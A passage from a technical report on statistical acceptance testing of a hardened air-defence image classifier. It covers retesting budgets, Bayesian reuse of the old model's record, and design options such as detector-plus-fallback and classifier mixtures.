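Developers seldom stop after one attempt. Suppose they submit five unacceptable models, each of which fails on 1 in 1,000 presentations or slightly more. If testers give each a new test at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, testers must limit each model's chance of wrongly passing to 1%, which takes 4,603 failure-free trials per model. Good models are also less likely to pass this longer test. For one with a true failure probability of 0.02%, the chance of passing falls from 55% to 40%.

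Collecting a new sample for every candidate is expensive. Renggli and colleagues worked out when testers can reuse one sample, which depends on what the developers learn from each result. If the developers learn only that a candidate failed, and the testers retire the sample as soon as one passes, then every earlier candidate must have failed before each new submission. Over five rounds, the testers therefore have five possible mistakes to guard against, the same number as with new samples. If the developers can keep submitting after a pass, more sequences of results are possible, and Renggli and colleagues allow for 2⁵, or 32, over five rounds. The table applies their reasoning to the failure-free test.

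| Arrangement for up to five candidates | Trials in each sample | Most new trials needed | Chance that an unacceptable model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sample each time, 5% each | 2,995 | 14,975 | Up to 23% |
| New sample each time, 1% each | 4,603 | 23,015 | At most 5% |
| One sample, retired after the first pass | 4,603 | 4,603 | At most 5% |
| One sample, still in use after a pass | 6,459 | 6,459 | At most 5% |

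One withheld sample of 4,603 presentations could therefore serve for five attempts, using a fifth as many presentations as a new sample for each attempt. The guarantee holds only if the testers don't tell the developers how many errors a candidate made or show them the images.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), from the University of California, San Francisco, and the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated a developer who submitted 50 changes to a model and learned only whether each one passed. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer kept any change that passed and pushed it further in the same direction. With no correction for repeated testing, the procedure approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. The corrected procedures kept this to the intended 10%. The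 test set had only 100 cases and the developer was trying to exploit it, so the 75% figure illustrates the risk but does not predict the rate for an honest programme.

Corrections can also block good updates. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, a developer kept retraining a model on new data, which usually improved it. An average of two updates passed under the simplest correction, which divides the permitted error equally among all possible histories. The average was as high as 5.5 under methods that reuse the permitted error from successful tests and account for the similarity between successive models.

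Keeping the failed images secret prevents the developers from learning what went wrong. This may matter less than it seems for a classifier that already fails rarely. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units as engineers fixed faults. That 3.6-fold improvement required total testing time to grow almost twelvefold, because the remaining faults were rarer. Developers can still use their own validation data to look for weaknesses, and the testers can release the sample once they have retired it.

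A programme that does not know how many rounds it will need can give each round a smaller share of the permitted error than the last. Balachandran suggests making each share proportional to 1/k², where k is the round number, so that the total never exceeds the limit. With a total limit of 5% and a new sample for each round, the failure-free test needs 3,492 trials in round one, 4,878 in round two, 5,688 in round three and 8,095 in round ten.

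These corrections do not prevent a gradual decline if testers compare each model only with the previous one. Five updates could each raise the failure probability by just under 0.05 points, pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05 points, and together raise it by almost 0.25 points. Testers should compare every candidate with the buyer's fixed limit, or subtract each permitted increase from the remaining margin. In the air-defence example, a single update could use up the entire margin.

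### Extra trials for rare vehicles and bad weather

A random sample of 2,995 presentations contains about 60 fixed-wing drones and 90 presentations in fog. Suppose the buyer also wants 95% confidence that the classifier fails on at most 1 in 100 presentations in each group. That takes 299 trials without a failure in each group, so the testers need 239 more presentations of fixed-wing drones and 209 more in fog.

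The unit can fly its own fixed-wing drones, but it has to wait for fog. If 3% of its 100 daily presentations are foggy, recording 209 more foggy ones will take about 70 days. A limit of 1 in 1,000 in fog would require 2,995 foggy presentations, which would take more than two and a half years to record. For conditions this rare, the buyer has to accept a looser limit, move the sensor to a foggier place, or rely partly on simulated fog.

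Like other hand-picked inputs, the extra trials do not count towards the overall limit, but they help testers measure performance in specific conditions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends measuring performance on separate subsets even when nobody knows how common each condition will be. Suppose the hardened classifier fails on 0.5% of presentations in fog and 0.04% of the rest. If fog affects 3% of presentations, the overall failure rate is 0.054%, which is within the limit. If the unit moves to a coast where fog affects 20% of presentations, the rate rises to 0.132%, which exceeds it. The buyer can calculate this without a new test only if the testers measured performance in fog separately.

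The number of trials also depends on how the buyer uses the separate claims. Suppose there are ten groups, each with a limit of 1 in 100. If the buyer accepts the classifier only when it passes in all ten, the testers don't need to correct for repeated testing. A classifier that is unacceptable in any group has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing overall. At 299 trials per group, the test takes 2,990 trials in total.

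If the buyer instead clears the classifier for each group in which it passes, each test adds a chance of clearing it wrongly. If the classifier is unacceptable in ten groups, the chance of wrongly clearing it for at least one is about 40%. To limit this risk, Balachandran divides the permitted error equally among the groups. With ten groups, each test then needs 99.5% confidence, which takes 528 trials per group and 5,280 in total.

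Each added group also gives a good classifier another chance to fail a test by bad luck. A classifier that errs on 0.02% of presentations in every group has a 55% chance of passing all ten tests if each has 299 trials, but only a 35% chance if each has 528. The testers should therefore limit separate claims to the few groups where hardening is most likely to reduce accuracy, and name those groups before testing.

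## Can the old model's record reduce the number of new trials?

The accepted air-defence classifier got 2,995 ordinary presentations right. That record can shorten the test of its hardened replacement if the assessor has good reason to believe that the replacement is at least as reliable on ordinary inputs. Hardening usually gives reason to believe that it is less reliable. In that case the published methods save few trials, and some require more new trials than a test that ignores the old record.

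These methods are Bayesian. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as test results come in. Few assessors could defend an exact probability for every possible rate, so in conservative Bayesian inference the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then finds the prior that gives the worst result among all those that fit these beliefs.

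### The most pessimistic view of a replacement

Littlewood and colleagues applied this approach to an old system, A, and a replacement, B, that does the same job in the same conditions. The assessor has confidence c that B's failure probability is no higher than A's. Engineers in several industries argue informally that a new system is no worse than the existing one, and c is a numerical measure of confidence in that claim.

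In the simplest case, the assessor knows A's failure probability, pA. With probability c, B is no worse than A, and the most pessimistic possibility is that it fails exactly as often. With probability 1 − c, B is worse, and nothing limits how much worse, so the pessimist assumes that it fails every time. B's expected failure probability, which is also the chance that it fails on the next input, is then at most

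c · pA + (1 − c) · 1 = 1 − (1 − pA)c

If pA is 0.001 and c is 0.9, the bound is 0.101. Almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt about B.

Normally the assessor has only a confidence bound on A's failure rate. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that A fails on at most 1 in 1,000 inputs. In the worst case, the 1% chance that A fails more often falls entirely within the 90% chance that B is no worse than A. B may then also fail on more than 1 in 1,000 inputs, even though it is no worse than A. That leaves a probability of 0.89 that B's failure rate is at most 0.001, and the bound on B's probability of failure rises to 1 − 0.89 × 0.999, or 0.111.

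Testing B lowers this quickly, since a system that always fails cannot pass even one trial. After n trials without a failure, the worst prior has two points. It puts probability M = 0.89 on a failure probability of exactly pA and the rest on a single higher value, z. The bound is

[M · pA · (1 − pA)ⁿ + (1 − M) · z · (1 − z)ⁿ] / [M · (1 − pA)ⁿ + (1 − M) · (1 − z)ⁿ]

with z chosen to make the result as large as possible. A very high z would almost never survive the test, and a z close to pA would add little. For 1,000 trials, the worst value is about 0.002, and the bound is 0.00104.

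Only the first row of the table comes from Littlewood and colleagues. The other two rows apply their formula to lower values of c.

| Confidence c that B is no worse | Before testing | After 10 trials | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.00513 | 0.00104 | 0.00100 |
| 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.0280 | 0.00129 | 0.00103 |
| 0.2 | 0.810 | 0.0694 | 0.00174 | 0.00107 |

The figures in every row stay at or above 0.001, however long the test. The assessor has said only that A is probably no worse than pA and that B is probably no worse than A, so the pessimist can still believe that both fail at exactly pA. If the old test showed only that A met the buyer's limit, this calculation cannot show that B is better than that limit.

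Littlewood and colleagues remove the floor by letting the assessor believe that A might have no faults. If the assessor is 50% confident that A is perfect and c is 0.9, the bound falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 trials and 0.000037 after 10,000. An assessor might be able to defend that confidence for a short, simple program that shuts down a reactor, but it is much harder to defend for an image classifier, which learns from samples and almost certainly mislabels something. If c were 0.2, the assessor would also have to be more than 80% confident that A is perfect to remove the floor.

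Another shortcut is to use the assessor's beliefs about A as the prior for B. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is optimistic, even if B is certain to be no worse than A. The beliefs about A include some chance of a very high failure rate, which a run of trials without a failure soon rules out. But if A is that bad, B could be better than A and still have a moderately high failure rate, which takes longer to rule out. In one of their examples, A's expected failure probability is about 0.001 and B is certainly no worse. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the conservative bound for B is 0.000138, while the shortcut gives 0.000083, which is 40% lower.

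### How confident can anyone be in a hardened model?

Littlewood and colleagues suggest that c = 0.5 is a cautious choice for ordinary bug fixes, because programmers are trying to reduce failures and succeed more often than they make things worse. Developers who harden a model are trying to reduce failures under attack, and on image benchmarks they usually increase ordinary failures. Only about three of the 186 hardened models in Bunzel's comparison beat their matched baselines on ordinary accuracy, so a c of 0.2 is generous for a hardened model.

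At that value, the bound after 1,000 failure-free trials is about 0.0017, well above the buyer's limit. The excess over pA is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trials, so B would need about 17,000 trials to reach the 0.00104 that c = 0.9 gives after 1,000. An assessor who ignored A and began by treating every possible failure probability for B as equally likely would get 0.000998 after 1,000 trials, which is slightly lower than even the c = 0.9 bound. Someone would have to defend that starting assumption, but could do so without an argument about hardening.

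A stronger record for A would reduce the number of new trials B needs. If A had passed 9,209 trials without a failure, the assessor could set pA at 0.0005 with 99% confidence. With c at 0.2, about 1,500 failure-free trials of B would then bring its expected failure probability below 0.001.

The air-defence programme is in a weaker position. Its old test gave 95% confidence, which leaves a 5% doubt about A if the assessor reads that confidence as a degree of belief. Three models in 186 would suggest a c of about 0.02. Whenever c is smaller than the doubt about A, as it is here, the bound stays at 1 however many trials B passes, because the pessimist can always suppose that B fails nearly every time and has been lucky. These beliefs are too weak for this method to use, so the result is not evidence that the classifier is hopeless.

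### From an expected rate to 95% confidence

The buyer asked for 95% confidence in a limit, which is different from an expected failure probability. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, extended the method to claims like the buyer's. In their version, the assessor also states how likely it is that each system meets a design goal stricter than the limit.

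Suppose the air-defence developers aimed for a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the buyer's limit. The table applies the formulas of Salako and colleagues to this invented case, with 2,995 failure-free trials of the old model. It shows how many failure-free trials of the new model would justify a 95% belief that it meets the limit.

| Belief that a model meets the goal | Belief that the new model is no worse | New trials |
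|---|---|---|
| 90% for the new model, old model ignored | None | 830 |
| 90% for both models | 95% | 511 |
| 90% for both models | 20% | 1,294 |
| 90% for the old model only | 95% | 562 |
| 90% for the old model only | 20% | 5,919 |

The beliefs in the last row are closest to the case of a hardened model. The developers may have had good grounds to expect the original classifier to meet its goal, but adversarial training has changed the weights. A 90% belief that the hardened version is ten times better than required would be hard to support. With the beliefs in the last row, the programme would need almost twice as many trials as the 2,995 in a full repeat, which requires no prior beliefs. If the assessor is instead 95% sure that the new model is no worse than the old one, the old record cuts the test to less than a fifth of a full repeat.

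Good evidence about the old model can raise the number of trials, as it does between the first and third rows. This happens because the stated beliefs allow for the possibility that B just misses the limit whenever A is excellent. A long clean record makes it more likely that A is excellent, and so, for the pessimist, that B is inadequate. Salako and colleagues found the same effect in an example about self-driving cars. As the failure-free distance in one city grew, the distance needed in a second city first fell, in some cases to zero, and then rose without limit.

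They expect readers to find such a belief absurd, and advise an assessor who encounters one to check whether the stated beliefs omit relevant evidence. The belief is less absurd for a hardened model, because a very accurate classifier may owe part of its accuracy to fragile features that adversarial training teaches it to ignore.

Salako and colleagues also list situations that could justify high confidence in the replacement, such as a better development process or the removal of known defects. The strongest is the addition of an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system, because the combination can fail only on inputs where the old system would also have failed. Hardening offers no such guarantee, since it can create errors on any input. Salako and colleagues warn assessors against picking whichever form of belief gives the shortest test, which they call unethical and dangerous.

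### Counting old trials at a discount

Power priors take a more direct route. Ye, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, describe the idea as raising the likelihood of the old data to a fractional power, δ, which sets the discount. If the old model passed n₀ trials without a failure, the likelihood of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ⁰, where p is the failure probability. Raised to the power δ, it becomes

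(1 − p)^(δ · n₀)

which is the likelihood of δ · n₀ clean trials. So 3,000 old trials at a weight of 0.5 count as 1,500.

The next table shows how this changes the air-defence test, assuming 3,000 clean old trials and an assessor who otherwise treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. The last column gives the chance that a hardened model that fails on 1 in 1,000 presentations would pass the shortened test.

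| Weight on old trials | Old trials count as | New trials needed | Chance that a model at the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,994 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 600 | 2,394 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 1,494 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 2,400 | 594 | 55% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0 | 100% |

The old model's record reduces the number of new trials needed only if it is given the right weight, and a wrong weight has serious consequences. A weight of 0.5 halves the length of the test but makes a model at the limit more than four times as likely to pass.

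American defence testers are already interested in such methods. Freeman and Kerr (2023), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, describe work by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a university group that advises the Pentagon's operational test office. To help new weapons reach units sooner, the team developed Bayesian methods that combine simulation results with data from contractor, developmental, live fire and operational tests. The report lists the normalized power prior among its abbreviations, but its summary does not recommend any particular discount. The sources of data it covers differ mainly in who ran the test and how realistic it was. Hardening changes the system being tested, so a weight that suited a contractor's radar trial would be of little help in deciding how much weight to give a classifier's results from before it was retrained.

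A history of similar updates would be the best basis for deciding how much weight to give the old model's record after hardening. If a programme had run large ordinary tests on a dozen classifiers before and after hardening them, it could see how well the old failure rates predicted the new ones. The public benchmarks can't supply this history because their error rates are far above 1 in 1,000.

Statisticians can also estimate the weight δ from the data, so that the old results count for more when the new ones resemble them. This works badly when failures are rare. If the hardened model passes its first 300 trials, its results look just like the old model's, and the estimated weight rises. But a model that fails on 0.5% of presentations, five times the limit, has a 22% chance of passing all 300.

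A low disagreement rate between the two versions could also support a high weight. But testers who have measured that rate don't need a weight, because they can use the rate as an upper limit on new errors.

A discount also cannot represent a belief that the new model is probably worse, because it only makes the old record count for less. If hardening raised the failure rate from 0.05% to 1.05%, any weight given to the old trials would pull the estimate towards the old rate. The confidence c in the method of Littlewood and colleagues at least lets the assessor state the likely direction of the change.

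### Long records of related trials

All these calculations treat each trial as independent, and a long old record makes that assumption more important. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a system that fails with probability x overall, and with probability λ if it failed on the previous input. It passes n trials in a row with probability

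(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, the trials are independent, and a classifier at the buyer's limit has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 in a row. The formula gives a 22% chance if half of all failures are immediately followed by another, and 74% if nine in ten are. The chance rises because clustered failures leave long stretches without any, and the whole test may fall within one of those stretches.

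Salako and Zhao then considered an assessor who only suspects clustering, for example giving it a 5% probability and giving another 5% to the opposite pattern, in which failures tend to be followed by successes. As clean trials accumulate, the conservative confidence that the system meets its target rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to look more like the product of clustered trials than of a reliable system. Suspecting the opposite pattern made no noticeable difference.

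This limits how much a programme can gain from a large archive. Several thousand old presentations from one site and one season may share the same few drones and the same weather, and giving each one half weight does not make them independent.

### Borrowing or starting afresh

The reasons for using the old model's record are cost and common sense. Wilson and Fronczyk (2016), in *Bayesian Reliability*, argue that historical data and results from similar systems are particularly valuable where testing is limited. Many military systems are upgrades of ones that the services have already tested, as Griffiths and Thompson (2014), in *A Bayesian Approach to Army Reliability Evaluations*, pointed out for the US Army. Salako and colleagues note that the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. They think one could reasonably call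 this rule draconian, because small changes only rarely ruin a system's reliability.

Hardened models, though, commonly lose some ordinary reliability. The rule in IEC 61508 looks much more sensible when the typical change makes a system less reliable.

The Army's independent evaluator has also traditionally been reluctant to use Bayesian methods and distrustful of expert opinion in buying decisions, according to Griffiths and Thompson. A c of 0.9 or a weight of 0.5 would usually be an expert's opinion, often that of someone who wants the update fielded. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, allows evaluators to use earlier tests as prior information, but says that this requires understanding both the system and the statistics.

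The old record may also describe conditions that have changed. Littlewood and colleagues show that their mathematics applies equally to an unchanged system in a new environment, if the assessor believes the new environment is no harder than the old one. They give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose designers wrongly believed this when they reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4. When an air-defence unit hardens its classifier because the enemy has new drones, both the model and its inputs have changed.

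The old model's results in fog are among the least safe to carry over, because hardening can reduce accuracy especially sharply there. Reusing old results is also most tempting in conditions such as fog, where new trials are slowest to collect.

For the air-defence classifier, starting afresh is the better choice. Borrowing from the old model's record could save about a month at most, and the assessor would have to defend a belief that most of the evidence contradicts. Borrowing would be easier to justify if the programme had measured a very low disagreement rate, or if the old model had passed a much longer test than the buyer required.

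The conservative calculation is still useful for checking other people's proposals. Littlewood and colleagues suggest running it backwards, to find what an assessor would have to believe for a more optimistic claim to hold. If the developers propose to stop after about 500 clean trials because the old model did so well, the table based on Salako and colleagues' formulas shows that they would have to be about 95% sure that hardening has not made the classifier worse on ordinary inputs, and 90% sure that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 of them. The buyer can then ask for the evidence behind both figures.

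## Which design and scheduling choices limit the retesting?

If every hardened model needs a fresh test, a programme can reduce retesting most by producing fewer hardened models or by limiting how many ordinary inputs the hardening can affect. The table compares five options for the air-defence classifier.

| Option | Old evidence that still applies | What testers still have to test |
|---|---|---|
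| Harden before the acceptance test | None exists yet | Ordinary inputs and attacks, once each |
| Keep the accepted model and add a detector with a hardened fallback | Results on inputs the detector lets through | How often the detector diverts ordinary inputs, how the fallback handles them, and attacks on the whole system |
| Mix an ordinary and a hardened classifier | Results on inputs where the ordinary label stands | Ordinary inputs and attacks, on the mixture |
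| Train the hardened model to avoid new errors | None | Ordinary inputs and attacks |
| Adjust robustness during use | None | Ordinary inputs and attacks, at every setting |

### Hardening before the acceptance test

The schedule that requires the least retesting finishes every change that could affect the classifier's outputs before formal testing starts. The developers harden the model, decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up, compress the network to fit its processor and set the alert threshold. They then freeze the result and record its hash. The testers run the acceptance test and the attack test on that exact file, so they run each test only once and both results apply to the same weights.

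The Department of Defense guidebook warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder for testers to generalise from particular tests, and it recommends involving test teams early in development. In the air-defence programme, testers and developers could use this early involvement to agree on the threat model, because increasing the perturbation budget later would probably mean hardening the classifier again.

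Developers have to choose the balance between clean and robust accuracy with their own validation data. They could train several versions and compare each with the same network before hardening. Bunzel argues that researchers should always report this comparison, since a business might accept a loss of 2 points in return for protection against attack but find a model that loses 10 points unusable. The air-defence buyer can't accept a loss of even 0.1 points, which is too small to measure on a validation set of ordinary size. The developers should therefore leave some accuracy to spare instead of choosing the version with the highest robust score, because a version only just inside the limit would probably fail the acceptance test.

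If the classifier does not steer the camera, the recordings will be the same whichever version the programme submits, so testers can record and label the presentations while the developers are still working. They can keep the recordings from the developers and run the frozen model on them as soon as it arrives.

It makes sense to run the attack test before the acceptance test. A model that fails the attack test will need more hardening, which would invalidate any acceptance test it had already completed. That acceptance test would also have used up one of the limited attempts on the withheld sample.

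A newly discovered attack can restart the whole process, because an attack test covers only the attacks that testers tried. But the acceptance test results remain valid until the developers change the model's weights in response. The programme should therefore first consider measures that do not change the classifier, such as asking operators to double-check certain objects or adding a second sensor.

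### A detector with a hardened fallback

Developers can also leave the accepted weights unchanged by putting a detector in front of the classifier. The detector checks inputs for signs of tampering, passes normal-looking ones to the accepted classifier, and diverts suspicious ones to a fallback, such as a hardened classifier. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which software monitors a complex component during use and switches to a backup when something looks wrong. The Department of Defense guidebook includes a runtime assurance architecture.

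The system can fail on an ordinary input in two ways. Either the detector lets the input through and the accepted model gets it wrong, or the detector diverts it and the fallback gets it wrong. So

P(system fails) = P(not diverted, accepted model wrong) + P(diverted, fallback wrong)

The accepted model's errors on the inputs it still handles cannot outnumber its errors on all inputs. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(accepted model fails) + P(diverted, fallback wrong)

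and the failure probability rises by at most the rate at which the detector diverts ordinary inputs and the fallback then mishandles them. That rate is the share of ordinary inputs diverted, multiplied by the fallback's error rate on those inputs.

If the detector diverts 1% of ordinary presentations and the fallback gets 2% of these wrong, the failure probability rises by at most 0.02 percentage points. If the accepted model fails on 0.02% of presentations, the whole system fails on at most 0.04%. At 0.04%, it has about a 30% chance of passing a new 2,995-trial test. The hardened classifier would have almost no chance of passing if it handled every presentation with the same 2% error rate.

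Assessors have to measure the fallback's error rate on diverted inputs, because these are not a random sample. A detector of unusual inputs may divert foggy scenes and rare aircraft, which are also hard to classify. If the fallback gets 1% of all presentations wrong but 10% of the diverted ones, an assessor who used the overall figure would expect an increase of at most 0.01 points. The real increase could be 0.1 points, which is the buyer's entire limit.

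The bound is useful only if the old test left room below the limit, as the 5,990-trial test would have done. The testers could then replay the recordings from that test through the detector and fallback. If neither caused a new error, the replay would support the claim that the rise fits within the remaining 0.05 points, with the same 90% combined confidence as in the paired test. The replay needs no new labels, and it is a fair test of new errors as long as nobody used the recordings to build the detector or the fallback.

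Sending diverted objects to the operator without a label would avoid fallback errors. If the buyer does not count a missing label as a failure, the failure probability cannot rise. Salako and colleagues' argument for adding a safety monitor to an unchanged system works best in this case. But with 2,000 birds a day and a diversion rate of 1%, the operator would have to make a decision on about 20 extra objects a day.

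Testers also need to check the switching. If the detector diverts some frames of a drone's flight but not others, the label may flicker between the two classifiers' outputs and disrupt the tracking. The switch might also act too late for the operator to respond. The guidebook recommends complementing physical testing with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a design. These methods suit the switching logic because it is much simpler than either classifier.

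The main objection to this design is that an attacker who knows how the detector works can search for an alteration that fools the classifier and that the detector does not flag. Carlini and colleagues' advice to assume that attackers know the defence applies here too, so a test that attacks only the classifier is weak evidence of how well the system resists attack.

An attacker could also try to trigger the detector instead of evading it. Painted patterns or cheap decoys might cause it to divert almost everything to the fallback. If the fallback fails on 1.05% of presentations, the unit's failure rate would then be more than ten times the buyer's limit. The bound still holds in this case, but the diversion rate would be much higher than the one testers measured in peacetime.

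### Mixing an ordinary and a hardened classifier

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) runs an ordinary and a hardened classifier on every input, with no separate detector. When the two disagree, it uses the hardened classifier's answer only if that classifier's confidence is high enough.

The mixture gives each class i the score

(1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x)

where g is the ordinary classifier's output, h is the hardened classifier's output, and α is a weight between 0.5 and 1. The ordinary classifier's output is a simple vote, with 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the others. The hardened classifier's output is a set of probabilities.

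Suppose the ordinary classifier chooses "bird" and the hardened one chooses "drone". "Bird" scores (1 − α) + α · h(bird), and "drone" scores α · h(drone). So "drone" wins the contest between them if

h(drone) − h(bird) > (1 − α) / α

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, α was 0.986, so the hardened classifier needed a lead of only about 0.014. That threshold is still meaningful because the method first changes the hardened classifier's raw scores. It puts them on a common scale, pushes the low ones towards zero and raises the results to a power, which shrinks a doubtful lead almost to nothing and enlarges a confident one.

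This works because hardened classifiers tend to be more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in a range of models, even when they compared correct answers on attacked images with wrong answers on unaltered ones. Ordinary classifiers can be almost certain of a wrong answer under attack, so the method discards their confidence and uses only the class they predict.

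Neither network needs retraining. The researchers attacked 1,000 images to measure the hardened classifier's confidence, which took about an hour for CIFAR-100 on one graphics processor. Searching 512 combinations of settings then took less than ten seconds on a laptop. The table gives clean accuracy, with robust accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Hardened classifier | Mixture |
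|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% (0%) | 93.27% (71.07%) | 95.19% (69.71%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% (0%) | 75.22% (42.67%) | 83.08% (41.80%) |
| ImageNet | 86.18% (0%) | 78.92% (59.56%) | 81.48% (58.50%) |

The mixtures closed a third to half of the gap in clean accuracy but lost 0.9 to 1.4 points of robust accuracy. The two classifiers in each pair have different architectures and training data, so hardening does not explain the whole gap. The results still compare well with other hardened models. The smallest loss among the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's per-pixel comparison is from a mixture of this kind. Bunzel credits it to *MixedNUTS*, but the figure matches an earlier mixture by the same group, which was 0.04 points more accurate than *MixedNUTS* on ordinary images.

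A mixture still needs a new acceptance test. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.3 points below the ordinary classifier's, so at least 3.3% of images went from right to wrong, which is 33 times the air-defence buyer's limit.

Testers can estimate this damage before the full test by counting how often the hardened classifier overrules the accepted one on ordinary recordings. They don't need labels, because they are only comparing the two classifiers' outputs. The count may be close to the true number of new errors. To simplify their tuning, Bai and colleagues assume that the ordinary classifier is right on every unaltered input that the hardened one gets right. If so, the hardened one is wrong every time it overrules the ordinary one on an unaltered input. Developers could lower α until it rarely overruled the ordinary one on these inputs, but the mixture would then be easier to attack.

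The mixture also needs a new attack test. The ordinary classifier's vote jumps from one class to another, so an attack that follows gradual changes in the loss cannot use it. Bai and colleagues built a smoother copy of the mixture to guide their attacks, and let the attacks partly bypass the change to the hardened classifier's scores. Without the bypass, they measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 42.97% instead of 41.80%. A test team that reused attack software meant for a single hardened classifier could therefore overstate the mixture's robustness.

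Running two networks also takes more computing power. The CIFAR-10 mixture needed about five times as many calculations per image as its ordinary classifier alone, so an armed force would have to repeat its tests of processing speed, power use and heat.

### Training against new errors

Developers can also try to make a hardened model repeat the old model's correct answers. Robustness-congruent adversarial training does this by training the model to give the correct label, to stay close to its own outputs from before the extra training, and to match the old model's outputs on attacked images that the old model got right. This method preserved robustness best in the further-training experiments by Angioni and colleagues.

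The researchers gave the three aims weights that added up to 1. In the four combinations they tried, the correct label had a weight of only 0.05 or 0.10, so most of the training went into imitating the two existing models. They chose the combination that gave the fewest new errors in total on ordinary and attacked images in a separate validation set.

In their ten CIFAR-10 replacements, the average rate of new errors on ordinary images fell from about 2.9% to 1.9%. The rates ranged from 1.10% to 3.29%, and even the lowest is 11 times the air-defence buyer's limit for all errors. On attacked images, new failures became rarer in seven replacements and more common in three. Angioni and colleagues say their method reduces these failures but doesn't completely prevent them.

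They also prove that a learning method with a limit on new errors can still approach the best model that meets the limit as training data grow. The gap from that best model shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as much data. The proof does not guarantee that a particular model trained on a particular set of images will stay within the limit.

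The air-defence case differs from these experiments because the old model was never hardened. Such a model gets many attacked images wrong, so it would probably have fewer correct answers for the new one to copy. Developers could add a term for ordinary images, but in Angioni and colleagues' experiments, a comparison method that trained only on ordinary images lost much of its robustness. Training against new errors could still improve a hardened classifier's chance of passing its acceptance test, but it can't replace the test.

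Developers would still need to retest a model on ordinary inputs if they changed only a small share of its weights. Wang and colleagues found that 5% of a network's weights received 67.7% of the total training signal from attacks, so developers might be able to harden a model by changing only those. However, setting those weights to zero sharply reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, which shows that they matter for those inputs too.

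### Robustness that operators can adjust

A unit might prefer high ordinary accuracy on quiet days and more robustness during an attack. Hou and Liu designed a network that can switch between the two. It takes an image and a number for the expected perturbation budget. A small added network turns that number into a scale and a shift for each group of internal values, so the same main weights produce different outputs at different settings. The additions increase the number of weights by 4.6%.

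The developers train the network on images attacked with varying budgets, and add extra training on unaltered images. The table shows how one such network, based on ResNet-18, performed on CIFAR-10 at three settings.

| Budget setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attacks of budget 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| 1 | 92.86% | 22.16% |
| 8 | 87.44% | 45.16% |

Changing the setting from 0 to 8 lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 points, so the network must classify at least 6.4% of ordinary images correctly at 0 but wrongly at 8. For testing, the settings behave like different models, so each needs its own acceptance test.

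The setting for no attacks does not restore the accepted model either. At that setting, clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower than for a ResNet-18 trained without attacks. With the same type of network on Tiny-ImageNet, the difference was 5.4 points. A programme that wants two modes could instead store the accepted weights and a separate hardened model. The old acceptance test would still cover the accepted weights, so only the hardened model would need a new test.

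A dial with a continuous range has more settings than anyone can test, so the developers should lock it to a few. Those few can still protect against attack budgets that fall between them. Hou and Liu tested their network at budgets of 3, 5, 6 and 7, which they had not used in training, by choosing the next higher setting available. The network was more accurate at all four than any of the models trained for a single budget.

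If the camera does not respond to the classifier, testers can run the same 2,995 presentations through every setting instead of collecting a new sample for each. Suppose the buyer accepts a system with five settings only if all five pass without an error. As with separate limits for each vehicle type, this rule needs no correction for repeated testing, but a good system can easily fail. If each setting has a true error rate of 0.02%, the chance that all five pass is 55% when they make the same errors and about 5% when their errors are unrelated.

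Averaging over the expected use of each setting would make the test easier but could mislead the buyer. Suppose the unit uses a low setting 90% of the time, with a failure rate of 0.02%, and a high setting 10% of the time, with a failure rate of 0.5%. The average is 0.068%, which meets the 0.1% limit. But during a long attack, the unit might use the high setting for weeks and fail at five times the permitted rate.

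A person or a program also has to choose the setting. Hou and Liu's network needs the threat level as an input, and they leave unknown threats to future work. If software chooses the setting, an attacker can try to mislead it, as with a detector, so the attack test has to cover that software as well as each setting. Each new setting of an adjustable mixture also needs a full test, even though Bai and colleagues can change their balance between clean and robust accuracy in seconds by rerunning a search.

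### A schedule for the air-defence classifier

Suppose hardening takes 21 days, a test team's attack campaign takes 10 days, and the unit's camera records 100 independent presentations a day. The classifier does not affect the camera, so testers can collect presentations at any time.

If the programme hardens the classifier after acceptance, the testers spend the first 30 days testing the original version. The test team attacks it from day 31 to day 40 and succeeds. The developers harden it by day 61, and the team finishes attacking the new version on day 71. By then, the testers have collected a second sample of ordinary presentations, so the hardened classifier can be ready that day.

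If the programme hardens the classifier first, the developers finish on day 21, while the testers are still collecting the sample. The attack campaign ends on day 31, a day after the sample is complete. The unit gets a hardened classifier 40 days earlier, and only one day later than it would have received the original version.

The next table compares the total testing in three cases, with a new sample of 2,995 presentations for every acceptance test.

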